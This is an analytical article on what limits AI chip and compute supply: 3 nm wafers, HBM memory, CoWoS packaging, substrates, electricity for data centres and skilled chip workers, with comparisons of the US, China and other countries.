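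At 288 gigabytes each, those 700,000 Rubin GPUs would also need HBM equal to about 5 percent of this year's demand. Phone makers will soon have fewer wafers to give up. If AI takes 86 percent of 3 nm output in 2027, only 14 percent will be left for phones and everything else.

### Memory or 3 nm wafers

In March, Chiam and colleagues at SemiAnalysis called 3 nm wafers one of the biggest constraints on AI. Two months later, Epoch AI described advanced logic as a softer constraint than memory. Much of the disagreement comes from the different periods they cover. Epoch AI's data end in 2025, when most AI chips still used 5 nm-class processes, while Chiam and colleagues were forecasting 2026 and 2027.

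The two sources also count different wafers. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* combines 3 nm and 5 nm wafers, which makes the four big designers' share look small. Chiam and colleagues count only 3 nm wafers and include the processors and networking chips in AI servers. A designer whose next chip needs 3 nm can't use spare 5 nm capacity unless TSMC can convert the line.

Prices suggest that memory is now scarcer than logic wafers. TrendForce expects HBM prices to more than double next year, compared with the 15 percent rise expected for 3 nm wafers this half-year. But TSMC seems to ration wafers by choosing which customers get them, so its prices probably understate the wafer shortage.

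Epoch AI reports that Nvidia has decided to put less memory in next year's flagship GPU. This would not let Nvidia make more chips if 3 nm wafers alone were limiting its output, but it makes sense if Nvidia expects to have more logic dies than it can pair with full-size memory. A smaller designer with a tighter allocation from TSMC could have the opposite problem, with memory on order but too few wafers to use it.

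## Advanced packaging

A designer that has logic wafers and memory still has to join them in one package. Packaging capacity limited AI chip output in late 2024 and early 2025. This shortage is the clearest case of a constraint that bound and then partly eased. TSMC's chief executive still described packaging as a limit on customers in July 2026, and the substrates underneath the chips have also become scarce.

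### How CoWoS joins logic and memory

CoWoS stands for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate, which is also the order of assembly. TSMC makes a wafer of interposers, which usually contain no transistors. Machines place the logic dies and HBM stacks side by side on this wafer and attach them through thousands of tiny solder bumps. TSMC then cuts the wafer into interposers, each with its dies on top, and attaches each one to a substrate.

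In an ordinary package, the dies sit directly on the substrate, and the substrate's wires are too coarse for HBM. A typical wire is about 10 microns wide and needs a gap of about the same size. An HBM stack is about 11 mm wide, so one substrate layer can fit roughly 550 wires to the stack, while the newest stacks need 2,048 for data alone. Lithography machines can print wires less than a micron wide on a silicon interposer. Older machines are adequate because these wires are still far coarser than the features of a logic die.

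Packages are also getting bigger. 张 reports that TSMC now mass-produces packages with five times the largest area that a lithography machine can print at once, and is developing versions with nine and fourteen times that area. A 12-inch wafer fits at most 16 packages of the current size, or five of the largest planned size. Growth in wafer capacity will therefore overstate growth in the number of chips, although each larger package holds more compute.

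### The shortage and TSMC's expansion

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output in late 2024 and early 2025. Their share fell to 80 to 85 percent as TSMC added lines during 2025. A high share alone would not prove a shortage, because a few buyers can dominate a market that has plenty of capacity. The fall suggests that supply was loosening, because TSMC had more CoWoS capacity left for other customers even though the four companies' spending on chip components more than doubled that year.

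The table combines estimates that Epoch AI uses for 2023 to 2025 with a forecast for 2026 that TrendForce reported in June. Growth is calculated from the midpoints of the ranges.

| End of year | TSMC's CoWoS capacity (wafers a month) | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | 2.6-fold |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | 1.9-fold |
| 2026 (forecast) | 120,000–140,000 | 1.9-fold |

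TSMC expanded its CoWoS capacity faster than analysts expected. *TSMC Ramps up CoWoS Capacity across Taiwan* (TrendForce, 2024) relayed a forecast of 90,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026. In mid-2025 the Taiwanese trade publication DIGITIMES forecast 88,000 and considered a shortage in 2026 fairly unlikely, partly because US restrictions would cut exports to China. By March 2026 TSMC had raised its target to 125,000, according to *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026). The new target was about 40 percent above the forecasts, but there was still a shortage, so the forecasters' main mistake was underestimating demand.

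Packaging plants are quicker to build than logic factories. An interposer without transistors needs no EUV lithography, and TSMC can add packaging lines without first developing a new logic process. TSMC can also reuse old buildings. It bought a factory in Tainan from the display maker Innolux. In December 2024, it expected to start packaging chips there within about a year.

TrendForce reports that TSMC has passed products with simpler wiring to outside packaging firms. The largest of these firms is ASE of Taiwan, which owns another packager, SPIL. Chiam and colleagues report that Nvidia went to the American firm Amkor to package H200s for China. Outside firms could add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month this year, which would bring the industry's total close to 200,000.

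Intel's alternative, EMIB, replaces the interposer with small silicon bridges set into the substrate under the edges of neighbouring dies, so only the connections between dies need fine wiring. Amazon and Google are adopting it for some of their AI chips. EMIB relieves the shortage of interposers but needs a more complicated substrate.

### Why full packaging lines prove little

In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues described CoWoS as tight but easing. They argued that TSMC plans its packaging capacity around its supply of 3 nm wafers, because it gains nothing from packaging lines that have no dies to package. If TSMC matches the two exactly, both run at full capacity and customers complain of shortages in both, but adding packaging alone does not produce more chips. Finished logic dies waiting for a packaging slot would be much better evidence that packaging is the binding constraint.

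TSMC was less reassuring in July, when its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth", according to TSMC's transcript. Wei welcomed a new version of EMIB because customers could use it to package more dies, and would then buy more wafers from TSMC. That reasoning holds only if some customers could get more wafers than they could get packaged. However, Wei was answering a question about competition from Intel and had a reason to sound unworried.

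Cost also makes it less likely that TSMC keeps packaging scarce on purpose. Its 2026 budget has $6 billion to $13 billion for packaging, testing, mask-making and other items, compared with $42 billion to $51 billion for advanced logic. A little idle packaging would cost TSMC much less than losing wafer orders, so it has good reason to build slightly too much. The July shortage therefore more likely came from underestimated demand or missing machines. TrendForce's *AI Competition Turns into a Supply Chain Arms Race* (2026) reported in April that the CoWoS shortage had spread to production equipment, and Wei said chip testers were also short.

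In June, investors quoted by TrendForce put the gap between CoWoS supply and demand at about 20 percent and expected it to shrink to 10 percent by the end of the year. Cortex Advisory's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* concludes from these figures that the binding constraint has moved to HBM. That is probably right for Nvidia, but a 10 percent gap could still hold back smaller designers. The estimated gap may also be too high, because customers who expect rationing tend to order more than they need. Wei joked that each customer tells the truth about its demand but that the combined total is not accurate.

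### Substrates

A substrate consists of layers of copper wiring separated by an insulating film. Most high-end substrates use a film called ABF from the Japanese company Ajinomoto. Larger packages need larger substrates with more layers, so each substrate uses more film and factory time.

ABF substrates were in short supply by July, and Wang (2026), in *AI demand pushes global ABF substrate market into shortage*, expected the shortage to last through 2028. Suppliers were asking Samsung for purchase guarantees or advance payments before reserving capacity for its customers' AI chips, according to Wang's *Samsung struggles to secure AI chip substrates, report says* (2026). By August, Nvidia, AMD and the big cloud companies were booking capacity through 2028 and pressing suppliers to plan expansions for 2029 and 2030, as Wang reported in *AI chip demand revives co-investment deals as ABF substrate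 capacity fills* (2026). In September, Wu's *AI chip upgrades shift substrate supply bottleneck from upstream materials to equipment* (2026) identified substrate-making machines as the limit, in which case more film alone would not end the shortage.

*AMD, Nvidia target substrate capacity amid 4x expansion constraints* (Wang, 2026) reports that Nvidia and AMD have since invested in the supply chain themselves. On 17 November, Nvidia announced that the Taiwanese company Kinsus would expand its dedicated substrate capacity for Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. Production should start in the second half of 2027, and Kinsus aims to reach full capacity in the third quarter of 2028. Nvidia also reached a substrate agreement with Samsung Electro-Mechanics and is expanding packaging with Amkor and SPIL.

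Advance payments and bookings two years ahead show that buyers expect substrates to be scarce, but they are weaker evidence that substrates limit output today. Nvidia began shipping its new Rubin systems in volume in the third quarter, and TSMC would have little reason to keep adding CoWoS lines if it expected a substrate shortage to leave finished interposers unused. The risk is greater in 2027, because the Kinsus expansion will add little supply before 2028. Companies without Nvidia's money to lock in supply would probably run short first.

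### China's strength in packaging

Packaging is one of China's relative strengths. Epoch AI notes that foreign chip companies have outsourced assembly and packaging to Chinese firms such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian for decades. Huawei's packaging needs are also modest by TSMC's standards. If a fifth of its packages fail and a dozen fit on each interposer wafer, its 1.5 million AI chips this year would need about 13,000 wafers a month. That is roughly what TSMC could process at the end of 2023 and a tenth of its forecast capacity now.

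Failed packages also waste China's scarce memory. If Huawei raised its packaging yield from 80 to 90 percent, it could make 12.5 percent more chips with the same memory.

Huawei is also relying on packaging to improve its chips. It plans to quadruple performance per chip between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, but SMIC's next process should increase transistor density by only 20 percent. Epoch AI expects most of the remaining factor of 3.3 to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Either would make each chip more powerful without getting much more compute out of each logic wafer. Bigger packages also have more parts that can fail, and each failure wastes more silicon and memory.

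China's weak point is ABF, the film inside the substrates. Ajinomoto has over 95 percent of the ABF market, and China makes less than 5 percent of what it needs, according to *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%* (James, 2026). Ajinomoto's reported 30 percent cut in supply to China followed new Chinese limits on rare earth exports. A cut of that size would probably not stop AI chip production, because PC and server processors use the same film and Chinese substrate makers could give AI chips priority while they test domestic replacements. Losing the film altogether would be far more serious.

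### Stacking logic dies

Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The transistors would still be 5 to 7 nm class, but two layers would share the same footprint. Signals between the layers would take short vertical paths instead of long wires across the chip, which saves time and power. For a phone chip due in 2026, with some of its logic folded into two layers, Huawei reports 54 percent higher density, 41 percent lower power use and a 13 percent higher peak clock speed.

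The solder bumps that hold HBM stacks together are too large and too far apart for splitting a logic circuit between two dies. LogicFolding instead uses hybrid bonding, which joins the copper pads on the two dies directly. The Chinese memory maker YMTC already does this for flash memory, but memory runs cooler than logic and tolerates defects better.

Huawei plans to practise the technique on several generations of phone chips before using it in an AI chip, the Ascend 990, in 2030. It targets a density equivalent to a 1.4 nm process in 2031. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack dies in 2028 in its Feynman generation, which uses TSMC's 1.6 nm process. Counting both layers, Feynman would have nearly four times the transistor density of that year's unstacked Ascend chips.

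Scaling up stacked chips from phone size is hard mainly because of yield and heat. When a factory bonds two whole wafers, it cannot remove the bad dies first, and a stack works only if both dies do. Epoch AI calculates that about half of the stacks would work if the dies were the size of Huawei's earlier Kirin 9020 phone chip, but only about 1 percent would with 800 mm² dies. Bonding tested dies one at a time avoids most of this loss. Dividing a design into smaller layers also avoids most of it, because smaller dies yield better.

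Heat is harder to avoid. A phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts, while an Ascend draws hundreds, and stacking puts one hot layer between the other and the cooler. Large stacked dies are also more likely to warp and are harder to align, test and supply with power.

US export controls don't cover most of the machines for bonding two layers, including the bonders themselves. The Dutch company Besi, the leading maker of machines that bond individual dies, got 45 percent of its sales from China in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27 percent in the first half of the year. The controls do cover machines for filling through-silicon vias and some for etching them, which makes it harder for Huawei to raise yields and add a third layer. Epoch AI thinks the 2031 target requires at least three layers.

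Even if all of this works, LogicFolding will not get more transistors out of each wafer, because two stacked layers use as much silicon as the same two dies laid side by side. Folding could offset part of SMIC's disadvantage in performance per chip, but each Ascend would need more good dies. If logic wafers are scarce in 2030, Huawei will have to choose between making stronger chips and making more chips.

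## Electricity and data centres

A packaged chip adds to a country's compute only once it has a building, cooling and electricity. China has more of these than its chips need. In the United States, operators have complained of power shortages since at least 2025, and analysts disagree about whether power or chips will run out first.

### From the chip to the grid

An Nvidia H100 draws up to 700 watts. Lao Mein (2024) used that figure in *Actually, Power Plants May Be an AI Training Bottleneck*, an early argument that electricity generation could hold back American AI. But chips use only about 40 percent of an AI data centre's power, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The rest goes to other server parts, networking, voltage conversion losses, and cooling.

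High-voltage lines bring power to a substation near the site, where transformers lower the voltage. Before a utility connects a large customer, it checks whether its lines and power plants can serve the extra load, and it may have to build more of both. One missing line or transformer can prevent a region with plenty of power plants from supplying a site.

A data centre with one gigawatt of capacity therefore has about 400 megawatts for its AI chips:

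chips per gigawatt = 400,000,000 watts ÷ watts per chip

Nvidia rates the B300 at up to 1,400 watts. Estimates for Huawei's Ascend 910C vary, and the table assumes 800 watts.

| Chip | Watts per chip | Chips per gigawatt | H100e per chip | H100e per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 700 | 570,000 | 1 | 570,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 1,400 | 290,000 | 2.5 | 710,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 800 | 500,000 | 0.76 | 380,000 |

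A gigawatt of B300s provides almost twice as much computing power as a gigawatt of 910Cs. The real gap may be wider, because Huawei links more chips into each system and the extra networking also uses power. The Nvidia figures look about right, because Epoch AI put the world's AI data centres at about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, when the stock of chips was about 15 million H100e, or 500,000 H100e per gigawatt for a mix of old and new chips.

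### Why power might limit the United States

In November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said on a podcast that his problem was not the supply of chips and that he might have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft CEO says the company doesn't have enough electricity*. He attributed this to the difficulty of finishing buildings fast enough in places close to power. Microsoft was therefore short of powered buildings, which is a narrower problem than a national shortage of electricity, although a national shortage would also be expected to leave chips idle.

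Long connection queues are further evidence, but people often confuse two kinds of queue. One is for power plants. About 2,061 gigawatts of proposed generation and storage are waiting to connect to the US grid, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory figures relayed by the American Public Power Association. The median plant takes over five years from request to operation. By the end of 2025, only 13 percent of the capacity requested between 2000 and 2020 was running, and developers had withdrawn 75 percent. The wait may be getting shorter. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) puts the median at 4.8 years for plants finished in the first half of 2026, down from 5.5.

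Delays in connecting power plants to the grid affect data centres only indirectly, by slowing the growth of electricity supply. *AI infrastructure supply and demand* (2026), a review of company filings, lists a median of 61 months from connection request to operation among the limits on AI. That figure closely matches the wait for power plants, so it is a poor estimate of the wait for a data centre.

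The other queue is for large users of electricity, and its size is a poor guide to real demand. The Texas queue grew from 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 226 gigawatts in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. By May 2026 it had reached about 439 gigawatts, 87 percent of it data centres, as lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record* calculates from the slides of the state's grid operator, ERCOT. Only 3.9 gigawatts were operating in March. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, expects all American AI data centres to need 100 gigawatts in 2030 if current trends continue, and the data centres in the Texas queue alone would use almost four times that.

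ERCOT says its demand forecasts are wrong because developers request connections too early, according to *As data centers seek to tap Texas' energy* (Cobler, 2026). It now studies projects in batches. Developers had to submit technical studies by 10 July to get into the first batch (ERCOT, 2026). The number that qualify will be a much better guide to demand than the length of the queue.

Capacity auctions provide stronger evidence that generation is scarce. PJM, which runs the largest US grid, from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina, pays power plants in advance to be available during peak demand. Its auction for 2027/28 cleared at the maximum price but still fell about 6.5 gigawatts short of its target. The plants it secured would leave a reserve of 14.4 percent above peak demand, against a target of about 20 percent. Because PJM caps the price, the result doesn't show how much higher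 bids would have gone. The shortfall also depends on PJM's forecast of demand, and Ostrovsky reports that some in the industry blame flawed forecasts for recent price rises in the region.

Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) forecast in *US Grid Constraints* that the United States will add 21 gigawatts of data centres this year. They expect the grid to gain only about 15 gigawatts a year of capacity that operators can count on at peak times, and factories and other new users need some of that. Solar farms and batteries will each add more than 20 gigawatts a year of rated capacity, but grid planners credit them with much less because solar farms all produce at the same hours and most batteries run for only a few hours. Gas plants could fill the gap, but waiting times for turbines and large transformers have grown from about 18 months to three or four years. On this forecast, the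 grid will have no spare capacity by 2027.

### Why money might shorten the delay

Epoch AI has argued since December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think. The main reason, according to Ostrovsky, is that energy costs little compared with hardware, so a company that can pay for chips can probably pay for power. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running a one-gigawatt site all year would cost about $700 million. The building and an on-site power plant often cost more than $20 billion, excluding chips (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026, *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*). Few operators would cancel a project even if electricity cost three times as much.

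Operators can bypass the grid by buying their own generating equipment. Elon Musk's xAI brought a 140-megawatt data centre online in 122 days using gas turbines. Others are buying gas engines and fuel cells, which manufacturers can deliver sooner than the largest turbines. Holbrook and colleagues count 22 manufacturers with large orders from off-grid data centres, up from 12 a year ago. AI companies have also become more willing to tolerate outages. Meta aims to keep many of its AI data centres running 99 percent of the time without backup generators, which makes private power much cheaper to build.

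Data centres could also use less power at peak times. Ostrovsky reports that the existing grid could supply another 76 gigawatts if data centres cut their annual consumption by 0.25 percent, equivalent to switching off for about 22 hours a year. Ostrovsky adds that data centres would already be doing this if it were easy.

Holbrook and colleagues estimate that a power plant for a one-gigawatt site costs about $5 billion, while AI companies can earn up to $100 billion a year from a gigawatt of compute. At a 90 percent gross margin, the plant pays for itself in 20 days. But this calculation credits all the revenue to electricity, and a gigawatt of compute also needs hundreds of thousands of chips. Without those chips, an extra power plant earns nothing. The calculation shows that operators can afford expensive power, but not that they are short of it.

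The main objection to Epoch AI's view is that it takes a long time to turn money into a working power plant. Krugman points out in *What Happens If AI Hits An Energy Wall?* that Musk needed turbines in Memphis because the grid had no power to spare. SemiAnalysis counts 75 gigawatts of firm orders for on-site AI power, but expects only about 3 gigawatts of American data centres to be running on it by the end of the year.

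Holbrook and colleagues explain that projects stall because lenders want a signed customer before they pay for equipment, while customers want a credible schedule, which a developer cannot offer without having ordered the equipment. An air permit can take a year or more. xAI put the power plant for its second Memphis data centre across the state line in Mississippi, where the turbines could run for up to a year without an air permit. Pipeline delays have held up a 1.3-gigawatt site for Oracle. Private power plants also need spare machines. OpenAI's off-grid campus in Texas will have more than 500 engines with a combined capacity of over 2.1 gigawatts, to run 1.4 gigawatts of computing equipment.

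SemiAnalysis agrees with Epoch AI that on-site power will let the largest companies keep building, but it also agrees with the pessimists that the grid cannot keep up. Most on-site plants ordered now will start running in 2027 or 2028, while grid connections are often delayed until close to 2030. Buying on-site power can therefore shorten the wait by a couple of years, but not eliminate it.

### What the four tests show

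McCulloch and Zileviciute (2017), in *Is Electricity Supply a Binding Constraint to Economic Growth in Developing Countries?*, reviewed 55 growth-diagnostic studies of 48 countries. Forty percent of the studies identified electricity as a binding constraint on growth, and 96 percent mentioned it. The review sorted the evidence by the same four tests that can be applied to AI chips.

High electricity tariffs were a poor sign of a shortage. The average tariff was 19 US cents per kilowatt-hour in countries where electricity was binding and 17 cents where it was not, a difference that was not statistically significant. The Kyrgyz Republic had a binding shortage at 3 cents because its government kept tariffs low. A better guide is the price companies pay for alternatives to grid power. In Uganda, power from a private generator cost two to six times as much as grid power. According to Holbrook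 and colleagues, American AI companies will pay twice as much to get power sooner, so electricity passes the price test at the sites where they want to build.

The evidence that output changes with the supply of power is weaker. Companies in Benin lost an average of 6.5 percent of their output to unreliable electricity. The closest equivalent for American AI is a statement in August by the server maker Supermicro that its revenue had fallen short partly because customers lacked power, cooling and networking, although its quarterly revenue had still risen by 91 percent.

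The clearest sign of a shortage of grid power is that businesses try to bypass the grid. About 60 percent of Nigerian businesses own a generator, though McCulloch and Zileviciute caution that many African companies would keep generators as a backup even if the grid never failed. American data centres are buying on-site plants as their main supply, which is harder to explain without a shortage. But most of the 75 gigawatts on order will arrive in 2027 or later, so the orders reflect the shortages operators expect, which may differ from what limits them today.

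Companies that already have power are doing well, as the last test predicts. TeraWulf, Hut 8 and Cipher used to mine bitcoin, which left them with large grid connections. They have signed data centre contracts worth about $57 billion in total. Renewal rents at Digital Realty, a big data centre landlord, rose 25 percent in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5 percent a quarter earlier. This is good evidence that powered sites are scarce, but it does not show that they are scarcer than chips.

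The review also gives a reason not to rely on companies' complaints. About a quarter of companies in sub-Saharan Africa named finance as their biggest obstacle, more than named any other, but only 12 of the 55 studies found that the cost of finance was binding. Companies complain about finance even when their projects would not deserve a loan. Similarly, 30 of the 42 companies in *AI infrastructure supply and demand* report a shortage of something, and many of them have a commercial interest in reporting one. For example, TeraWulf's chief executive calls access to power the defining constraint on AI, and the company leases out sites that have it.

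### Chips or power in 2026

Most evidence from 2026 points to chips as the main constraint, with power close behind. Chiam and colleagues wrote in March that packaging and data centre power had been constraints earlier in the AI boom, but that the industry was now "firmly in the silicon shortage phase". In August, *AI infrastructure supply and demand* concluded that memory was the binding constraint and that electricity would replace it from 2027. Musk told Tesla's investors in July that the company would not have enough AI chips, and named memory, logic and packaging as the problems to solve.

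The limits set by chip supply and power are close. At 710,000 H100e per gigawatt, Nvidia's estimated 2026 output of 23 million H100e would need about 32 gigawatts. If 78 percent of it went to the United States, the country would need about 25 gigawatts of new capacity, while SemiAnalysis expects 21 gigawatts. These estimates are too rough to show which limit is lower. Nvidia's new Rubin chips do more work per watt, which lowers the need for power, while Google's and Amazon's chips raise it. Chips sold late in the year will not need power until 2027.

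Idle equipment would show whether chips or power is the binding constraint. Rising rents for old chips do not, because a shortage of either would push them up. Since Nadella's remark, there has been little sign of large stocks of chips waiting for power. An executive at IREN, which rents out GPUs, said in May that there were no idle GPUs in the market. Microsoft may be unusual, since it builds at many sites and its chips can arrive before a particular building is ready.

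Memory and electricity could both limit AI compute in 2027. Suppliers expect memory to stay short throughout the year, and SemiAnalysis expects the grid to have no spare capacity left. If both limits bind, a new power plant would add compute only where an operator already had chips on order.

### China's spare power

China connected 429 gigawatts of new generating capacity in 2024, about ten times as much as the United States, according to an analyst quoted by the Delaware Valley Journal. Wind and solar made up 83 percent of it, so the total overstates how much new demand China could serve around the clock. But China also added 54 gigawatts of coal and gas plants that year.

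Huawei's estimated 2026 output of 870,000 H100-equivalents would need about 2.3 gigawatts at the 910C's efficiency, or 4 percent of the coal and gas capacity that China added in 2024. Another power station would therefore not increase China's compute this year.

Spare power becomes useful when chips arrive. The 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong would need about one gigawatt, which China could supply easily. To run as much new compute as the United States will get from Nvidia this year, about 18 million H100e, China would need about 47 gigawatts at the 910C's efficiency. The American grid would take three years to add that much dependable capacity, while China added more than that in coal and gas plants alone in 2024. China can also make up for weaker chips by using some of its spare power to run more of them. If Huawei's memory shortage eases and China has suitable buildings, it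 could put new chips to work faster than American operators could.

### Countries that import their chips

Most countries make no AI chips, so their supply depends on what they can buy and run. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Europe's major publicly known AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than a single Amazon site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses. Gulf states, meanwhile, offer developers energy and capital.

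The Gulf's binding constraint is more likely to be permission to import chips. The 2023 US rules extended licence requirements for advanced chips to dozens of countries. If a Gulf country had two gigawatts of power ready but US licences for only 100,000 B300s, the chips would need 350 megawatts (100,000 × 1,400 watts ÷ 0.4), and more than four fifths of the power would go unused. War can also change which constraint binds. In April, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, caused by the war in Iran, could slow data centre building and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

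Europe's limit is harder to identify, because its small stock of chips may reflect companies renting American compute rather than a shortage of power or licences. Britain, at least, has a grid problem. Mytton, in *AI's power problem*, describes how the country built a lot of wind power in northern Scotland without enough transmission to use all of it, and adds that grid operators are cautious about connecting new customers because they must protect supplies to existing ones. A developer in the south of England may therefore be short of power for lack of a transmission line, even when Scottish wind farms have electricity to spare. Finance is the other likely limit, and the evidence for it would be sites that have power and permission to build but no tenant willing to sign a long lease.

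## Skilled workers and manufacturing know-how

Countries that want to make their own AI chips also need people who know how to make them. Analysts can measure power in gigawatts and memory in stacks, but they have no similar unit for skill. Skill shortages are easy to miss because they seldom stop a factory. Instead, they delay its opening or lead to too many faulty dies, and outsiders may blame the machines.

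### Workers, experts and organisations

"Talent" can mean three things, the simplest of which is the number of trained workers. McKinsey's *New tactics for new talent* estimates that a leading-edge factory processing 20,000 to 45,000 wafers a month employs 1,100 to 1,350 engineers and 950 to 1,200 technicians. If technicians are scarce, broken machines wait longer for repair and the factory processes fewer wafers than its equipment could handle, which from outside looks like a shortage of equipment.

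A few experts can matter more than hundreds of other staff. Santos and Hani describe a firm that struggled to hire two foreign managers with experience of its business for a new software branch in Jordan. Without them, it would most likely have invested in another country instead. After hiring them, it opened the branch and soon employed about 100 local engineers. Counting Jordan's engineers would not have revealed the problem. In chipmaking, the equivalent experts are people who have already brought a new process into volume production.

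Other knowledge is spread across an organisation. SMIC's 7 nm process has more than 60 layers, and a small change to one can spoil another. Each engineer understands a few steps well, and the rest of the knowledge is in machine settings, maintenance records and long relationships with suppliers, so a rival that hires one engineer gets only a fragment. Know-how in simpler industries spreads more easily. The Korean company Daewoo trained 130 workers for Desh, a Bangladeshi garment maker, and 115 of them later left to start their own export firms.

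### Learning curves and ramp-up

A new process starts with many defects, and engineers trace their causes one by one as wafers come off the line. This period is called the ramp-up. A simple learning curve assumes that defect density falls by the same percentage each time the factory's total output doubles:

D = D1 × N^(−b)

D1 is the defect density after the first month, N is total output divided by that month's output, and b is the speed of learning. If each doubling of total output cuts defect density by 20 percent, b is 0.32. The table applies that invented rate to a factory that processes the same number of wafers every month, starts at 0.46 defects per square centimetre, and makes dies the size of the Ascend 950's.

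| Months of production | Defects per cm² | Yield of a 400 mm² die |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.37 | 23% |
| 4 | 0.29 | 31% |
| 8 | 0.24 | 39% |
| 16 | 0.19 | 47% |

Yield triples without any new machines, but most of the gain comes early. An experienced team that could start the factory at a yield of 0.29 would save three months.

Know-how therefore differs from the other inputs in the fixed-proportions formula because it changes how much of each input a working chip uses. Doubling the yield of logic dies has the same effect as doubling the number of logic wafers, which raises output a great deal if logic is the binding constraint and not at all if memory is. How much another good engineer adds to output depends on the stage where that engineer works.

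SMIC and TSMC have used the same model of ASML scanner for their 7 nm processes, so comparing their yields gives a rough idea of how much know-how matters. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's defect density in 2023 at about twice TSMC's. At those densities, 39 percent of the Ascend 910C's dies would work if made at SMIC and 63 percent if made at TSMC, so TSMC would get about 60 percent more good dies from the same number of wafers. Differences in other machines may explain some of that gap, but much of the rest probably comes from TSMC's experience of processing far more wafers.

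### Signs of a shortage

Skills bind only if they are scarcer than the inputs they work with, Santos and Hani argue. They apply the same four tests that economists use for other inputs. The price test needs some statistics, because wages also reflect schooling and age. They use a standard equation named after the economist Jacob Mincer:

ln(wage) = a + b1 × years of schooling + b2 × years of experience + error

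An economist could add a term for people who have worked in an advanced chip factory to a wage regression. If they earn much more than chemical engineers with the same schooling and experience, and few of them are unemployed, their skills are probably scarce. In a similar comparison for Panama in 2010, after a long boom, foreign workers earned 47 percent more than comparable Panamanians.

Attempts to get around a shortage are easier to observe. Employers fly in staff from abroad, pay signing bonuses and poach from one another. Spending on training is a weaker sign of a shortage. In Ecuador, 74 percent of firms trained their workers, the third-highest share in the world, but fewer than 5 percent called an inadequately educated workforce a major obstacle. Vacancies are also ambiguous, because a firm may leave a post empty rather than pay the wage needed to fill it.

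### TSMC in Arizona

TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in April 2021 and planned to make 4 nm chips there in 2024. In July 2023 it postponed production to 2025, and its chairman, Mark Liu, blamed "an insufficient amount of skilled workers" (Fortune, 2023). According to IET, the British engineering institution, Liu meant people who could install equipment in a chip factory, which is a narrower shortage than a lack of people to run one. TSMC sent about 500 people from Taiwan, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Delays Arizona Fab Deployment to 2025, Citing Shortage of Skilled Workers*.

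TSMC had an interest in blaming the workforce. It was asking the US government for visas for its Taiwanese specialists at the time, and Fortune (2024) reports that the site also had safety and management problems. But other companies had similar trouble. Karsten and Koslosky (2026), in *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce*, report that a shortage of electricians and pipefitters with cleanroom experience caused delays and cost overruns on big projects in Arizona and Ohio.

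By October 2024, yields at TSMC's Arizona factory had passed those in Taiwan, according to Fortune. That would be surprising if yield depended mainly on the skills of local workers. More likely, TSMC brought its procedures and some of its experienced people to Arizona. It was also already making 4 nm chips in Taiwan, so it had worked out much of the process before the Arizona factory started. A new company with the same building and machines would have had to work out most of that itself.

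The labour shortage seems to have delayed TSMC in Arizona by about a year. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the first factory was increasing production and contributing to profits by July 2026. TSMC planned to start moving machines into the second factory in the last quarter of 2026 and into the third in September 2027. *TSMC expansion strengthens Arizona's talent pull as advanced manufacturing shifts west* (Lee, 2026) cites local estimates that about 100,000 people a year are moving to Arizona, though most probably do not work in the chip industry.

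### Forecasts of an American shortfall

The best-known forecasts come from the industry and its consultants. The Semiconductor Industry Association, publisher of *Chipping Away* (2023), represents American chip companies, which want more training money and visas. McKinsey published *Reimagining labor to close the expanding US semiconductor talent gap* in 2024. SEMI Foundation (2026), part of the trade association SEMI, publicised a newer estimate made with McKinsey when it launched a training network that it runs with federal funding.

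| Forecast | New workers needed | Shortfall | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor Industry Association | 115,000 by 2030 | 67,000 | Graduation rates stay the same |
| McKinsey | not comparable | 59,000–146,000 by 2029 | Low end: government-backed training meets its targets |
| SEMI Foundation | 189,000 in 2026–2030 | 127,000–157,000 | Training output stays the same |

These forecasts cover the whole industry, not just AI chips. At McKinsey's staffing levels, 127,000 engineers and technicians could run about 50 leading-edge factories, while TSMC's first four in Arizona would need only about 10,000. The forecasts also assume that nobody responds to the shortage. McKinsey's *Seeking wafer makers* suggests that training programmes might eliminate the shortage of technicians.

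The number of Americans making chips and electronic components fell from about 401,000 in 2023 to 368,400 in early 2026, according to *The State of the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* (2026) by Amtec, a staffing firm. A shortage of workers could cause such a fall, but then trained people should find jobs quickly. Karsten and Koslosky report that more than 900 people completed a ten-day technician course in Arizona, but employers had slowed their hiring and many of the graduates surveyed afterwards were still looking for work.

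The evidence of a shortage is stronger for engineers. In 2022 the industry was short an estimated 13,000 workers, including 7,000 engineers and 4,000 technicians and tradespeople. Foreign students earned six in ten of the advanced degrees in relevant subjects in 2024, so visa rules directly affect the labor supply. Engineers new to the industry also need one to two years of extra training. Participants in a workshop that Karsten and Koslosky drew on worried more about researchers and engineers with advanced degrees than about technicians.

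### The US-persons rule

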